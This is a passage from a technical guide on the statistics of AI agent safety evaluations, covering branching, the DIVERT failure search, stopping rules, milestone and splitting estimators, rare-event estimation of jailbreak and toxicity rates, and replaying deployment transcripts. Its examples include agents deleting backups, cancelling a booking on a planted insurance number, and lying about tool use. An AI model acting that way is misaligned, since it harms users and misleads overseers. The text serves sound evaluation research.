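| 32 per point, Bonferroni | 384 | 5% | 0.32 |
| 8 per point, then 32 new ones at each end of the largest drop | 160 | 5% | 0.20 |

The last design is efficient, but it cannot correct a wrong choice in the first stage. With eight continuations per point, a single true drop of 0.3 would be the largest observed drop only about 40% of the time.

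In one analysis, the SWE-bench study marked the onset of failure at the first drop that passed a 5% test, without such a correction. On artificial curves where V never changed, this rule marked an onset in 19% of cases.

An evaluator with no money left for new continuations can split the old ones, using one half to pick a step and the other half to estimate its drop. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which compares corrections for selection in randomised experiments, explains that splitting removes the bias but widens the interval and makes the choice less reliable. Holding out four of the eight continuations raises the standard error of a drop from 0.245 to 0.346. Cross-fitting repeats the process with the halves swapped and averages the two estimates. Since the two halves may lead to different steps, the average describes the selection procedure rather than any one step.

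The same problem arises when a developer tries many prompts on a benchmark and reports the best score. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called SIREN for this case. SIREN splits a separate set of questions many times, uses one part of each split to weight the candidate prompts and the other to score them, and averages the results. Its bootstrap redraws questions and accounts for each question's effect on the weights.

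What the estimate measures depends on the weights. In the main experiments, a prompt that scores 0.8 gets only 1.22 times the weight of one that scores 0.6, or a 55% to 45% split between the two. The estimate is therefore close to the average score of the shortlisted prompts, which is a poor guide if the developer plans to use only the best one.

Weights can also correct for selecting runs by outcome, provided every run had a known, nonzero chance of selection. Suppose 20 of 100 fresh runs deleted the backups. The evaluator branches at step 10 from all 20 of these and from 10 of the other 80, chosen at random. The plain average of the 30 prefix values would be about 0.29. If she gives each of the ten a weight of 8, because each represents eight runs, the expected average is

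$$\frac{20 \times 0.35 + 10 \times 8 \times 0.1625}{20 + 80} = 0.20$$

Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of 15 for the 30 prefixes. This procedure is useful for quantities that can't be estimated from the 100 original outcomes, such as the average effect of an edit. She doesn't need it for p, which she can estimate from those outcomes with a standard error of 0.04. If she had branched only from the 20 runs with deletions, no weights could make the sample represent the other 80.

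### Searching for failures with DIVERT

DIVERT chooses branch points deliberately because it is designed to find failures. A language model reads a finished customer-service conversation and picks the customer message whose replacement would change the agent's behaviour most. It then writes three alternatives that keep the customer's goal. DIVERT continues the conversation with the one that differs most in meaning from the original.

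The search works moderately well. In the airline tests of Nakash and colleagues, six full conversations per task exposed failures in 40 tasks, while two full conversations plus four branches exposed failures in 43, using slightly fewer tokens. In one example, the replacement message supplied an insurance confirmation number, and the agent cancelled a reservation even though its records showed no insurance.

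The study also measured what each component contributes. Across three domains, with 12 conversations per task, choosing the branch point but letting the customer continue normally raised the number of failures per 100,000 tokens from 13.6 to 15.1, but the number of tasks with a failure fell from 78 to 75. Adding the new messages raised the number of tasks to 80, and choosing the most different message raised it to 81. Branching by itself mainly reduced the tokens needed to find each failure, and the unusual messages exposed failures in more tasks.

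Neither measure is a failure rate, because failures per token increase when conversations use fewer tokens, and the number of tasks with at least one failure grows with more attempts. Nakash and colleagues avoid one bias by taking the original conversations in turn, without favouring failed ones. But the choice of branch point depends on the whole conversation, including what happened after that point, and the new messages don't occur as often as they would with ordinary customers.

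Suppose that 5% of ordinary customers would supply an insurance number at a certain point. The agent fails with 60% of these customers and 10% of the others, so the ordinary failure rate is 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.125. If the search supplies the number in half of its branches, it sees a failure rate of 0.35. To correct this, the evaluator divides the ordinary probability of each kind of message by its probability under the search:

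$$0.5 \times 0.6 \times \frac{0.05}{0.5} + 0.5 \times 0.1 \times \frac{0.95}{0.5} = 0.125$$

DIVERT does not record these probabilities, and the choice among three candidates makes them hard to calculate. Weighting also fails if ordinary customers write messages that the search would never produce. In a check by another model, the new messages strayed from the customer's purpose slightly less often than the original ones (25% against 28%). That makes the new messages plausible, but it doesn't show how common they are. Methods for estimating rare events can also concentrate on promising prefixes, but they keep the weights needed for an unbiased estimate.

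### Stopping early

Looking at the results repeatedly and stopping when they seem clear is another form of selection. An ordinary 95% interval misses the true value 5% of the time if the evaluator looks once, at a sample size fixed in advance. With five equally spaced looks, the chance that at least one interval wrongly excludes zero is about 14%.

The problem is much worse with constant monitoring. In *AV-AIVAT*, Li, Chen and Huang (2026) simulated 2,000 comparisons between poker agents with no true difference. In each comparison, they checked an ordinary confidence interval after every hand from the 30th to the 5,000th, and declared a difference as soon as the interval excluded zero. This produced false positives in 61% of the comparisons, typically after 59 hands.

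A confidence sequence is a series of intervals wide enough to allow for every look. If μ is the true average and CI_t is the interval after t observations, it guarantees that

$$\Pr(\mu \in \mathrm{CI}_t \text{ for every } t) \ge 1-\alpha$$

With α = 0.05, at least 95% of the time every interval in the series contains the true value, so the evaluator can stop whenever she likes. At any given sample size, the interval is wider than one designed for that sample size alone.

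### AV-AIVAT

AV-AIVAT combines confidence sequences with a correction for luck. At each random event with known probabilities, such as the deal of a card, it subtracts the estimated value of the actual outcome and adds the average estimated value of all possible outcomes. The correction averages zero, so it reduces noise without biasing the result. The value estimates may use only earlier hands, so no hand influences its own correction. In 71,439 hands played by 15 configurations of language-model agents, the correction reduced the variance by a median factor of 54.

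How many hands this saves depends on the kind of confidence sequence. Li and colleagues measured how many hands it took to reach a precision of ±1 big blind, the larger of the two forced bets. Uncorrected results needed a median of 74 times as many hands as corrected ones with an asymptotic sequence, whose guarantee is only approximate in finite samples, but only 1.37 times as many with a sequence designed for exact guarantees.

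The exact method saves so little because it has to allow for the largest possible result. If no hand can win or lose more than B, its half-width after t hands is at least

$$\frac{4B\ln(2/\alpha)}{t}$$

For B = 200 big blinds and α = 0.05, this is 2,951/t, so the evaluator needs at least 2,951 hands for a precision of ±1, however little the results vary. Even the 1.37 is not fully guaranteed, because the limit of 200 follows from the rules for uncorrected results but is unproven for corrected ones.

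The 74-fold saving comes with too many false positives. At a nominal 5%, the asymptotic method's false positive rate averaged 7.1% across the uncorrected and corrected data. It was 12.4% for the corrected data alone, which implies about 1.8% for the uncorrected data. In the simulation with constant monitoring, the rate was 10.4%, far below 61% but still about twice the nominal rate. Tuning can help. When Li and colleagues chose the settings on 400 simulated matches of a smaller poker game, the method wrongly excluded the true value in at most 8 of 400 new matches.

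Many agent evaluations could use a confidence sequence but not this correction for luck, because nobody knows the probabilities of the random events. But yes-or-no outcomes lie between 0 and 1, so the exact method doesn't need an uncertain assumption about the largest possible result, as it does in poker.

### optstop

AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a tool that ends parts of an evaluation once their estimates are precise enough. It tracks a 97% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, for each question and for each combination of model and task. Sampling stops when the interval is narrower than a chosen width, or when more data barely narrows it. The second rule saves money, but it can leave an interval wider than the evaluator wanted.

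Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested the tool in nine settings, most with 200 questions and ten repetitions of each. The tool would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials. The scores at the stopping point differed from the full-run scores by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most, on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the full-run scores are only estimates of the true rates, and they include the trials from before the stopping point.

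Stopping at a chosen precision is safer than stopping at a favourable result, because the width of an interval doesn't depend directly on which model is ahead. But for yes-or-no outcomes, the interval is narrowest near 0 and 1, so a streak of early failures can end the test too soon. In a simple model with a flat prior, 68 failures in a row at the start make the 97% interval narrower than 0.05. If the true success rate is 2%, this happens 25% of the time.

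optstop therefore multiplies the width by five while the estimated rate is below 1%. In the simple model, it would then take 348 failures in a row to stop, which happens less than 0.1% of the time at a true rate of 2%. At a true rate of 0.2%, it still happens about half the time, so the safeguard doesn't make the tool suitable for very rare behaviour.

Pilditch distinguishes the promised width from coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value. In one simulation, nominal 94% intervals from the tool's model for yes-or-no outcomes covered the true value only about 80% of the time, which the paper attributes to small samples. An evaluator who needs reliable coverage should test it on simulated data similar to her own. AISI recommends trying the tool on finished evaluations first, then having it report what it would have saved during a full run, and only then allowing it to stop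 trials.

The questions must come in random order, since otherwise the early ones may be easier than the rest. With agents, run length also matters because short runs finish first. In ALFWorld, successful runs were shorter than failed ones, so an evaluator who analysed runs as they finished would overestimate the success rate. She should start runs in random order and wait for every run in the batch to finish before each look at the results.

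With branching, she also has to apply the stopping rule to prefixes. Otherwise, continuations of a single prefix could end the test. If she counts each prefix's average outcome as one observation, the interval will narrow only as she adds new runs.

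## Estimating rare behaviour by stages

Stopping rules save little when a behaviour is very rare, because nearly every run ends without it. The relative standard error of a directly sampled rate, meaning the standard error divided by the rate itself, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

The relative standard error of the estimated rate depends on np, the expected number of rollouts that show the behaviour. It falls to 30% when the evaluator expects about 11 such rollouts. If the agent deletes the backups once in 1,000 rollouts, that takes about 11,000 rollouts, which cost $22,000 at two dollars each. At $89.9 each, the cost of the most expensive research tasks, they would cost about $1 million.

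Rates this low still matter when many people use a model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, point out that if a chatbot receives 2.5 billion messages a day, a behaviour with a probability of one in a million occurs thousands of times daily. Searching for prompts that trigger the behaviour doesn't measure its rate. *SCARCE* (2026) notes that automated searches for jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safety training, can show that a jailbreak is possible but not how likely one is among realistic users.

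### Multiplying the success rates of stages

The milestone method divides a task into subtasks that the agent has to complete in a fixed order. If Mᵢ means that the agent has completed milestone i, then

$$P(\text{success}) = P(M_1)\prod_{i=1}^{k-1} P(M_{i+1}\mid M_i)$$

for a task with k milestones. The evaluator estimates each factor separately, by starting the agent from a state in which the earlier milestones are already complete. Phuong and colleagues introduced the method in a 2024 study of dangerous capabilities. Later that year, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested how accurate it is.

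Suppose a task has three stages of equal length, and the agent passes each with probability 0.1, so p = 0.001. A hundred full runs would contain no success about 90% of the time. A hundred attempts at each stage take about the same amount of compute and typically produce ten successes per stage. The product of the three observed rates has a relative standard error of 54%, compared with 316% for the hundred full runs. Direct sampling would need about 3,400 runs to match the 54%.

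Højmark and colleagues prove that the product of the stage estimates never has a higher variance than direct sampling if each stage gets as many attempts as direct sampling gets full runs. The proof treats the stage estimates as independent, which is only roughly true if later attempts start from earlier successes. If just one attempt passes the first stage, every later attempt continues from that one state, and the estimate depends heavily on how good that state was.

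### Fixed paths and fixed starting states

The test used ten short tasks, such as fixing a program and then using its output in a calculation. GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 attempted each task 100 times from start to finish and each of its milestones 100 times. The researchers graded the full runs in two ways. Strict grading required the correct value at every milestone, in order, while outcome grading required only the correct final answer.

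Under strict grading, only one of the ten true rates fell outside the interval from the milestone method. Under outcome grading, seven did, all of them above the interval. The table shows six of the tasks.

| Task | Milestone estimate | Upper limit of interval | Strict grading | Final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scavenger hunt | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| Freon volume | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
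| Food sales | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Secret Santa | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Collatz sequence | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Fibonacci square | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

The "true" rates are estimates from 100 runs, with standard errors of up to 0.05, so a small gap like the one for the Collatz task could be due to chance. The gaps for the scavenger hunt and the freon task are far too large to be chance. In the freon task, a third of all runs reached the right answer without getting every milestone right, and the milestone method cannot count them. It estimates the probability of succeeding along one prescribed path, which is at most the probability of succeeding at all. When the task tests a dangerous capability, this underestimate makes the agent look safer than it is.

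These tasks suited the method because each subtask used the result of the one before. In a large code base, an agent can often fix several bugs in any order, so a fixed sequence would miss more of its successes. The full runs used the same prompts as the milestone attempts, including the instructions to submit intermediate results, so the comparison does not measure whether those instructions change how the agent works.

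The starting state can introduce another bias. Phuong and colleagues started each stage from a model solution written by a person. Suppose the agent completes the first milestone half the time. Half of its successes leave tidy code, from which it finishes the task with probability 0.6, and the other half leave messy code, from which it finishes with probability 0.2. The true success rate is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. If the evaluator starts every second-stage attempt from a tidy model solution, she gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, and more attempts won't correct the error. The estimate can also be too low if the agent works badly with text it would not have written.

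Højmark and colleagues avoided this problem by starting each attempt from a randomly chosen success at the previous milestone. They also gave each attempt the same number of remaining messages as the chosen run had at that point. A written solution has no remaining message count, so the evaluator would have to invent one.

### Expert best-of-N

Phuong and colleagues proposed a different method for tasks that the agent cannot solve even with milestones. At each step the model writes N possible messages, and the software sorts them by the probability that the model gives them. A human expert picks the first one that seems to make progress. If the expert picks message number i_j at step j, the estimated success rate is

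$$\prod_j \frac{1}{i_j(i_j+1)}$$

The factor comes from information theory. The values 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1, so they can serve as prior probabilities for which message the expert will pick. A choice further down the list has a lower prior probability, so it counts as more help.

The method amounts to importance sampling, which, like the correction for DIVERT's messages, weights each sample by its ordinary probability divided by its probability under the search. The factor 1/(i(i + 1)) is not that ratio, because if nearly every message makes progress, the correct weight for the step is close to 1, but the factor is at most 1/2.

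One test task only asked the agent to double a number repeatedly, with eight milestones. The agent succeeded in 96% of full runs, but the estimated success rate was 0.004, about (1/2)⁸. For the freon task, the estimate was 0.002, while the true success rate was 91%. All ten estimates were too low and showed little relation to the true rates, although each came from only three guided runs.

No conversion of expert help into probability can fix this. As Højmark and colleagues point out, one can add trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing "hello world", until it needs as much recorded help as a hard one. The two tasks would then get the same estimate despite very different success rates.

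### Splitting with weights

Højmark and colleagues recommended drawing on rare-event methods from other sciences, including weighted ensemble sampling. Weighted ensemble sampling belongs to a family of methods called splitting, which copies samples that move towards the rare event and drops others. Ulam and von Neumann conceived the idea in the late 1940s, according to Webber and Weare's *Variance estimation for splitting and killing schemes* (2022). Chemists now use splitting to estimate reaction rates, and geophysicists use it to study extreme weather.

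Weighting the copies keeps the estimate correct. If a prefix stands for 1/100 of the probability and the evaluator makes ten copies, each copy gets a weight of 1/1,000. The copies then continue independently, and at the end she adds up the weights of those that show the behaviour. Unlike the milestone method, splitting doesn't require every success to pass through the same stages, so a run that reaches the behaviour by an unexpected route still counts at its own weight.

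The number of copies is a compromise between variance and computation. *A Splitting Method for SDE Terminal-Law Estimation* (2026) summarises a classical analysis that supports keeping the population stable. If one sample in ten reaches the next level, making ten copies of each survivor keeps the number of samples steady. With five copies, the number halves at every level and may reach zero. With 20, both the number of samples and the computation double at every level.

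### Weighted ensemble sampling

Weighted ensemble sampling fixes the total number of samples in advance. Liu and colleagues adapted it to language models in October 2026. Their algorithm starts N replies to one prompt, each with weight 1/N, and repeats four operations at chosen points in the text:

1. Extend every prefix with new text from the unmodified model.
2. Group the prefixes that seem similarly likely to end in the behaviour.
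3. Give each group a number of places, and fill them by drawing prefixes from the group with replacement, in proportion to weight. Some prefixes get several copies and others none.
4. Divide the group's total weight equally among its copies.

Suppose four prefixes each have weight 1/4. Three look benign, and one looks as if it may lead to the behaviour. Each group gets two places.

| Group | Prefixes before | Total weight | Copies after | Weight of each copy |
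|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 3 | 3/4 | 2 | 3/8 |
| Promising | 1 | 1/4 | 2 | 1/8 |

The new weights are 3/8, 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8, which still add up to 1. Half the computation now goes to a group with a quarter of the probability.

To see why the estimate stays unbiased, suppose that the benign prefixes have values of 0, 0.01 and 0.02, and the promising one has 0.20. Before the copying, the weighted sum of the values is 0.23/4 = 0.0575. A benign copy has an average value of 0.01, so the expected sum afterwards is

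$$2\times\tfrac{3}{8}\times 0.01 + 2\times\tfrac{1}{8}\times 0.20 = 0.0575$$

In general, each of the n_b copies in group b has weight W_b/n_b, where W_b is the group's total weight. Each copy comes from prefix i with probability wᵢ/W_b, so the group's expected contribution is the sum of wᵢVᵢ, the same as before. Extending the text also leaves the expected sum unchanged, because the value of a prefix is the average of the values of its extensions. Every reply begins with the empty prefix, so the sum starts at p, and it ends as the estimate. The estimate's expected value is therefore p for any number of samples and any way of grouping, provided the grouping uses only what has happened so far and each occupied group keeps at least one copy.

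The same argument applies to the milestone method if its starting states are drawn at random from earlier successes. The product of the stage rates is then an unbiased estimate of the probability of passing every milestone in order.

Grouping does affect the variance, which has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \sum_{\text{stages}} E\Bigl[\sum_i w_i^2\,U_i\Bigr] + \sum_{\text{stages}} E\Bigl[\sum_b \frac{W_b^2}{n_b}\,D_b\Bigr]$$

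Uᵢ is the variance that the next piece of text adds to the value of prefix i, and D_b is the variance of the prefix values within group b. The Uᵢ term comes from the model's random choices, and a good allocation reduces it by giving small weights to the prefixes with the most uncertain outcomes. The D_b term comes from randomly choosing which prefixes to copy, and it is zero if all prefixes in a group have the same value.

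The table applies the formula to the four prefixes, assuming that the next piece of text completes the reply. The poor grouping puts the promising prefix with the benign ones valued at 0 and 0.01.

| Treatment of the four prefixes | Variance from new text | Variance from copying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copying | 0.0118 | 0 | 0.0118 |
| Good grouping | 0.0078 | 0.00002 | 0.0078 |
| Poor grouping | 0.0165 | 0.0024 | 0.0189 |

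The good grouping lowers the variance by a third, and the poor one raises it by 60%. With the poor grouping, there is a 44% chance that neither copy in the large group comes from the promising prefix. If one does, it has a weight of 3/8, so a single outcome changes the estimate substantially.

### Tests on toxic stories and jailbreaks

Liu and colleagues first tested the algorithm on a small model that writes children's stories. A separate classifier scored each story for toxicity. For one prompt, they generated 1,048,576 stories directly and found 13 that were highly toxic, which gave an estimated probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. They then ran each version of the algorithm with 40 random seeds and 14,336 samples per run.

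One version grouped unfinished stories by their toxicity score throughout. The hybrid versions first clustered the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text, and later switched to the toxicity score. An early prefix may contain nothing toxic yet, so its score is a poor guide to how the story will end, whereas the internal representations may already hold some information about the ending.

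| Grouping | Average estimate (× 10⁻⁵) | Standard deviation across seeds (× 10⁻⁵) | Gain over direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.14 | 7.00 | 0.18 |
| Toxicity score only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 0.38 |
| Layer 3, then score | 1.19 | 2.93 | 1.01 |
| Layer 3 and last layer, then score | 1.25 | 2.07 | 2.02 |
| Layer 4, then score | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.16 |

The gain is the number of direct samples needed to match the precision of one sample from the method. Direct sampling with the same budget has a standard deviation of 2.94 × 10⁻⁵, so a standard deviation of 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ gives a gain of (2.94/2.00)² = 2.16. The best groupings therefore halved the number of samples needed, while a random grouping needed more than five times as many as direct sampling.

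Even with the best grouping, the standard deviation was larger than the average estimate. An estimate that can't be negative and varies this much is usually too low and occasionally much too high, so one run is unreliable. Reaching a relative standard error of 20% would take about 65 runs, or 930,000 samples, compared with two million for direct sampling.

The paper also lists how far each average was from the reference, for example 1.0% for the grouping by layer 3 and the last layer. These figures mean little, because the reference is based on 13 stories and has a relative standard error of about 28%. The gains are also uncertain. With 40 seeds, the 95% interval for a gain of 2.16 would be about 1.3 to 3.2 if the estimates were normally distributed, and it is wider for estimates as skewed as these. The table also shows configurations selected from a larger set, which favours those with lucky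 results.

In the jailbreak test, Llama-3.1-8B answered harmful requests, with 1,024 samples per run and five seeds. The reference rates come from 10,000 directly sampled replies. The last column was calculated with the binomial formula.

| Kind of request | Reference rate | Hybrid estimate | Its standard deviation | Standard error of 1,024 direct samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 0.0259 | 0.0223 | 0.0052 | 0.0050 |
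| Hate and harassment | 0.0379 | 0.0319 | 0.0076 | 0.0060 |
| Illegal goods | 0.0025 | 0.0031 | 0.0007 | 0.0016 |

The method was no more precise than direct sampling for the two more common behaviours. For the rarest, its variance was about a fifth of direct sampling's, though five seeds give only a rough measure of variance. The method came closer to the reference rates than two rival methods that the paper tested with the same budget.

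### Reusing the samples under a new definition

Safety teams sometimes change what counts as harmful after an evaluation. With weighted ensemble sampling, the evaluator can regrade the final texts and add up the weights of those that fit the new definition. The new estimate is also unbiased, because the texts came from the unmodified model and the proof doesn't depend on which behaviour guided the grouping.

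Liu and colleagues tested this by lowering the toxicity threshold in three steps, from 5 to 3, without generating new stories. The reference rate rose from 4.39 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.89 × 10⁻⁴. At the lowest threshold, the version that began with layer 4 gave 2.85 × 10⁻⁴, while the two importance-sampling methods gave 1.13 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.21 × 10⁻⁴, less than half the reference. Those two methods had learned to generate stories that met the original definition. The better such a method concentrates on those stories, the fewer it produces that meet only the new definition.

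The test is easy because each new definition included all the stories that met the old one and used the same score. A grouping designed to find toxic stories might leave very few samples of an unrelated behaviour, so the estimate for that behaviour would be unbiased but noisy. The evaluator should fix the new definition before reading the texts. Estimates for the old and new definitions use the same samples, so one cannot be used to confirm the other.

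### Other estimators from 2026

In multilevel splitting, the evaluator defines a score that rises as a sample gets closer to the rare event, and sets a series of increasing thresholds for that score. The probability of the event is the product of each threshold's probability of being passed, given that the sample passed the previous one. The adaptive version sets each threshold from the current samples, for example at the score that the top tenth exceed. It then drops the samples below the threshold, copies the rest, and varies the copies with MCMC moves.

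Parulekar and Liu apply this method to a model's internal activations. They estimate how often a random input makes one particular token the model's top prediction for the next token, and their score is that token's lead over the highest-ranked alternative. The method needs access to the model's internals because it samples activations from a distribution fitted to real ones. Any mismatch in the fit biases the result, and in their tests this caused some severe underestimates.

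For their models of one, two and four layers, they could compare the estimates with frequencies in 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. These frequencies are imprecise for the rarest tokens, since an event with probability 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times in that many inputs. Their method was less biased than the strongest rival, which tended to overestimate. An evaluator who considers underestimates much worse than overestimates might still prefer the rival.

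*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) varies the prompt instead, and needs only the model's replies. Its system, RareTrap, uses a second model's vocabulary to turn random numbers into prompts. It then uses subset simulation, a form of splitting from structural engineering, to find prompts that cause extremely long or repetitive replies. It needed as few as 200 evaluations per estimate. But the estimated probabilities apply only to these artificial prompts, and change with the model that supplies the vocabulary. They can be used to compare models on the same prompts, not to estimate how often real users would see the behaviour.

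*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling without stages. The method alters the model's weights until it shows the behaviour often, then multiplies each sample's contribution to the estimate by the ratio of its probabilities under the original and altered models. The training needs access to the weights and a substitute score that changes smoothly with them. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, with training included. The estimates are still coarse. With 128 samples of GPT-2's output, the 95th percentile of the error for events below 10⁻⁷ averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16.

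*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) applies MCMC to whole replies and combines samples from several distributions that favour high scores to different degrees. When Yang and colleagues tried this method on events with known probabilities below about 10⁻⁵, it never reached them. They suggest it failed because small changes to a text seldom lead to a very different one.

| Estimator | What varies | What it needs | Check on accuracy |
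|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Reply to one prompt | Restarts from a prefix and a useful signal for grouping | Direct sampling, 10,000 to about a million replies |
| Parulekar and Liu | Input | Activations and a fitted distribution | Frequencies in 2³² inputs, very small models |
| Yang and colleagues | Reply to one prompt | Model weights and a smooth substitute score | Independent reference rates for over 300 events |
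| *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* | Reply to one prompt | A score for whole replies | Direct sampling, which cannot verify the rarest events |

RareTrap is not in the table because its probabilities depend on its own prompt distribution, so there is no outside rate to compare them with. Direct sampling from the same prompts could still check the larger probabilities.

Splitting seems the easiest of these approaches to adapt to agents with tools, because it needs only valid restarts and some signal of progress. But each copy needs its own restored environment, and a fault in the restoration would bias the estimate at every stage. Importance sampling is harder to adapt to long runs, because the ratio for a run is a product over all its tokens and can become extremely variable.

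### Why surviving samples look too consistent

Because attempts are copied, many of the final samples share ancestors. In the three-stage example, about ten attempts pass the final milestone. If all starting states are equally good, they descend from only about five of the original attempts. When starting states differ in quality, the better ones have more descendants, and the number of surviving ancestors falls faster.

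As with continuations of one prefix, the spread of related samples does not show how lucky their ancestor was. If no original sample took the most common route to the behaviour, the surviving samples can vary little and still give an estimate that is far too low.

With the best grouping in the toxic-story test, 77% of the final stories were toxic, or about 11,000 per run. If these stories had been independent and equally weighted, the relative standard error would have been about 1%. But the actual standard deviation across seeds was 160% of the reference rate, about what direct sampling would give if it produced an average of 0.4 toxic stories per run.

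Kish's effective sample size depends only on the weights, so it cannot show this problem. Liu and colleagues report effective sample sizes of 752 for the best grouping and 4,085 for the random one, although the random grouping was far less precise. Thinning the final samples would not help, because it discards samples without adding ancestors.

### Independent repetitions

The most dependable error bar comes from repeating the whole procedure with new seeds, from the empty prefix onwards. If R repetitions give estimates with a standard deviation of s, their average has a standard error of s/√R. This works for any of the methods above and accounts for every source of randomness, including the choice of groups or thresholds. Forty estimates with an average of 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ and a standard deviation of 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ give a standard error of 0.32 × 10⁻⁵ and a 95% interval from about 0.65 × 10⁻⁵ to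 1.93 × 10⁻⁵.

The evaluator can divide one large run into ten smaller ones for this purpose. Weighted ensemble estimates are unbiased at any run size, so the average of the ten is unbiased too, but each run needs enough samples to fill its groups. If the estimates are skewed, ten runs may miss the rare large values. The average and the standard error will then both be too small, and the t multiplier doesn't correct for that.

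### Error bars from ancestry

A single run can also provide an error bar if the software records which original sample each final one descends from. Chan and Lai (2013), in *A general theory of particle filters in hidden Markov models*, derived such an estimator for particle filters, a kind of SMC method that tracks a hidden quantity through noisy data. It is essentially the clustered standard error with ancestors as the clusters. For a weighted estimate p̂ from N original samples, the version given by Webber and Weare amounts to

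$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \sum_a c_a^2 - \frac{\hat p^2}{N}$$

where c_a is the total weight of the descendants of original sample a that show the behaviour. Suppose that 60 of 100 final samples show it, each with a weight of 0.0001, so that p̂ = 0.006. The 60 samples descend from three of the 100 originals:

| Original sample | Descendants with the behaviour | c_a |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0.004 |
| B | 10 | 0.001 |
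| C | 10 | 0.001 |
| The other 97 | 0 | 0 |

The squares add up to 0.000018, so the standard error is 0.0042. Treating the final samples as independent would give a standard error of 0.0005, less than an eighth as large.

Chan and Lai tested their estimator on 500 simulated data sets in which the hidden quantity jumped at random times. The correct value was within two standard errors of the estimate between 94.8% and 97.4% of the time, close to the 95.4% that theory predicts.

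In *Variance estimation in the particle filter*, Lee and Whiteley (2015) explain a closely related estimator using pairs of samples. The variance of p̂ is the average of p̂² minus p². The run gives p̂² directly, and products of outcomes from samples with different ancestors give an estimate of p². With a correction factor for the number of samples and rounds, the variance estimate is unbiased for probabilities that the filter estimates as products of stage averages.

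They also estimate how much of the variance each stage adds. The evaluator can then assign samples to stages in proportion to the square root of each stage's contribution. In one simulation with a single surprising observation, reallocating samples this way lowered the variance by a factor of about 40, but in a more ordinary case the gain was less than a factor of two.

The ancestry estimator can also overestimate the variance. Most splitting methods keep the total number of samples fixed and control the number of copies closely, so when one sample gets more copies, others get fewer. Webber and Weare show that this negative correlation causes the overestimate. In their simulations with 1,000 samples, it was slight when the process had a long memory and large when it had a short one. An estimator that treats the final samples as uncorrelated was far too low when the memory was long. Webber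 and Weare recommend reporting the ancestry estimate as an upper bound on the variance and the uncorrelated-sample estimate as an approximate lower bound.

The upper bound also fails after many rounds of copying, because all samples eventually descend from a single original (Olsson and Douc, 2017, *Numerically stable online estimation of variance in particle filters*). The ancestry estimate then falls to zero, as the clustered standard error does when an evaluator has only one prefix. Using more samples or copying less often only delays this.

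One proposal is to trace each sample's ancestors back only a fixed number of rounds, so that several distinct ancestors remain. This omits the variance from earlier rounds, but the omission becomes negligible as the number of rounds traced grows, provided that the influence of early states on later ones gradually fades. This condition often fails for agent runs, because an agent that misreads its instructions in the first few steps may never recover. If only a few of the original samples have surviving descendants, the evaluator should rely on independent repetitions instead.

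## Replaying transcripts from another model or from real use

A developer preparing to release a new model usually has few transcripts of it, but may have millions of conversations between real users and the old model. To reuse one, an evaluator cuts it off just after a user message and lets the new model reply. A grader then checks the new reply for misbehaviour.

The user's messages are real, but the old model wrote the earlier replies, and these influenced what the user said next. Replay therefore estimates how the new model behaves in situations that the old model helped to create. If d_old(h) and d_new(h) are the shares of prefix h in conversations with the old and new models, and m(h) is the probability that the new model misbehaves in its next reply, then

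$$\text{replay} = \sum_h d_{\text{old}}(h)\,m(h), \qquad \text{true rate} = \sum_h d_{\text{new}}(h)\,m(h)$$

Suppose a conversation becomes risky if the assistant offers early on to run commands on the user's computer. The old model makes this offer in 10% of conversations and the new one in 30%. The new model misbehaves in 20% of its replies in risky conversations and 1% of its replies in others. Replaying the old model's transcripts gives an estimated misbehavior rate of 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 2.9% for the new model, but its true rate is 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 6.7%.

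The bias is the difference in how often the two models reach the risky state times the difference in misbehaviour rate between the states, which is (0.1 − 0.3) × (0.20 − 0.01) = −0.038. If the new model made the offer less often than the old one, replay would overestimate the rate.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

In June 2026 OpenAI published the largest test of this method, which it calls deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) compared forecasts for three model releases with what happened after each one. The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models of the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of the other three. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models. The sample left out business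 accounts, programming tools and conversations with attached files, so the rates describe only the remaining traffic.

The researchers sampled user messages uniformly, kept each conversation up to the sampled message, and generated one new reply. A conversation with 20 user messages was therefore 20 times as likely to be chosen as one with a single message, and the results are rates per reply. Another model graded each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about tool use.

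Many of these rates are tiny, so the researchers measured errors as ratios. A forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 replies is off by a factor of two whether the true rate is 5 or 20. To avoid dividing by zero, they estimated each rate from K cases in N replies as

$$\frac{K+\tfrac12}{N+1}$$

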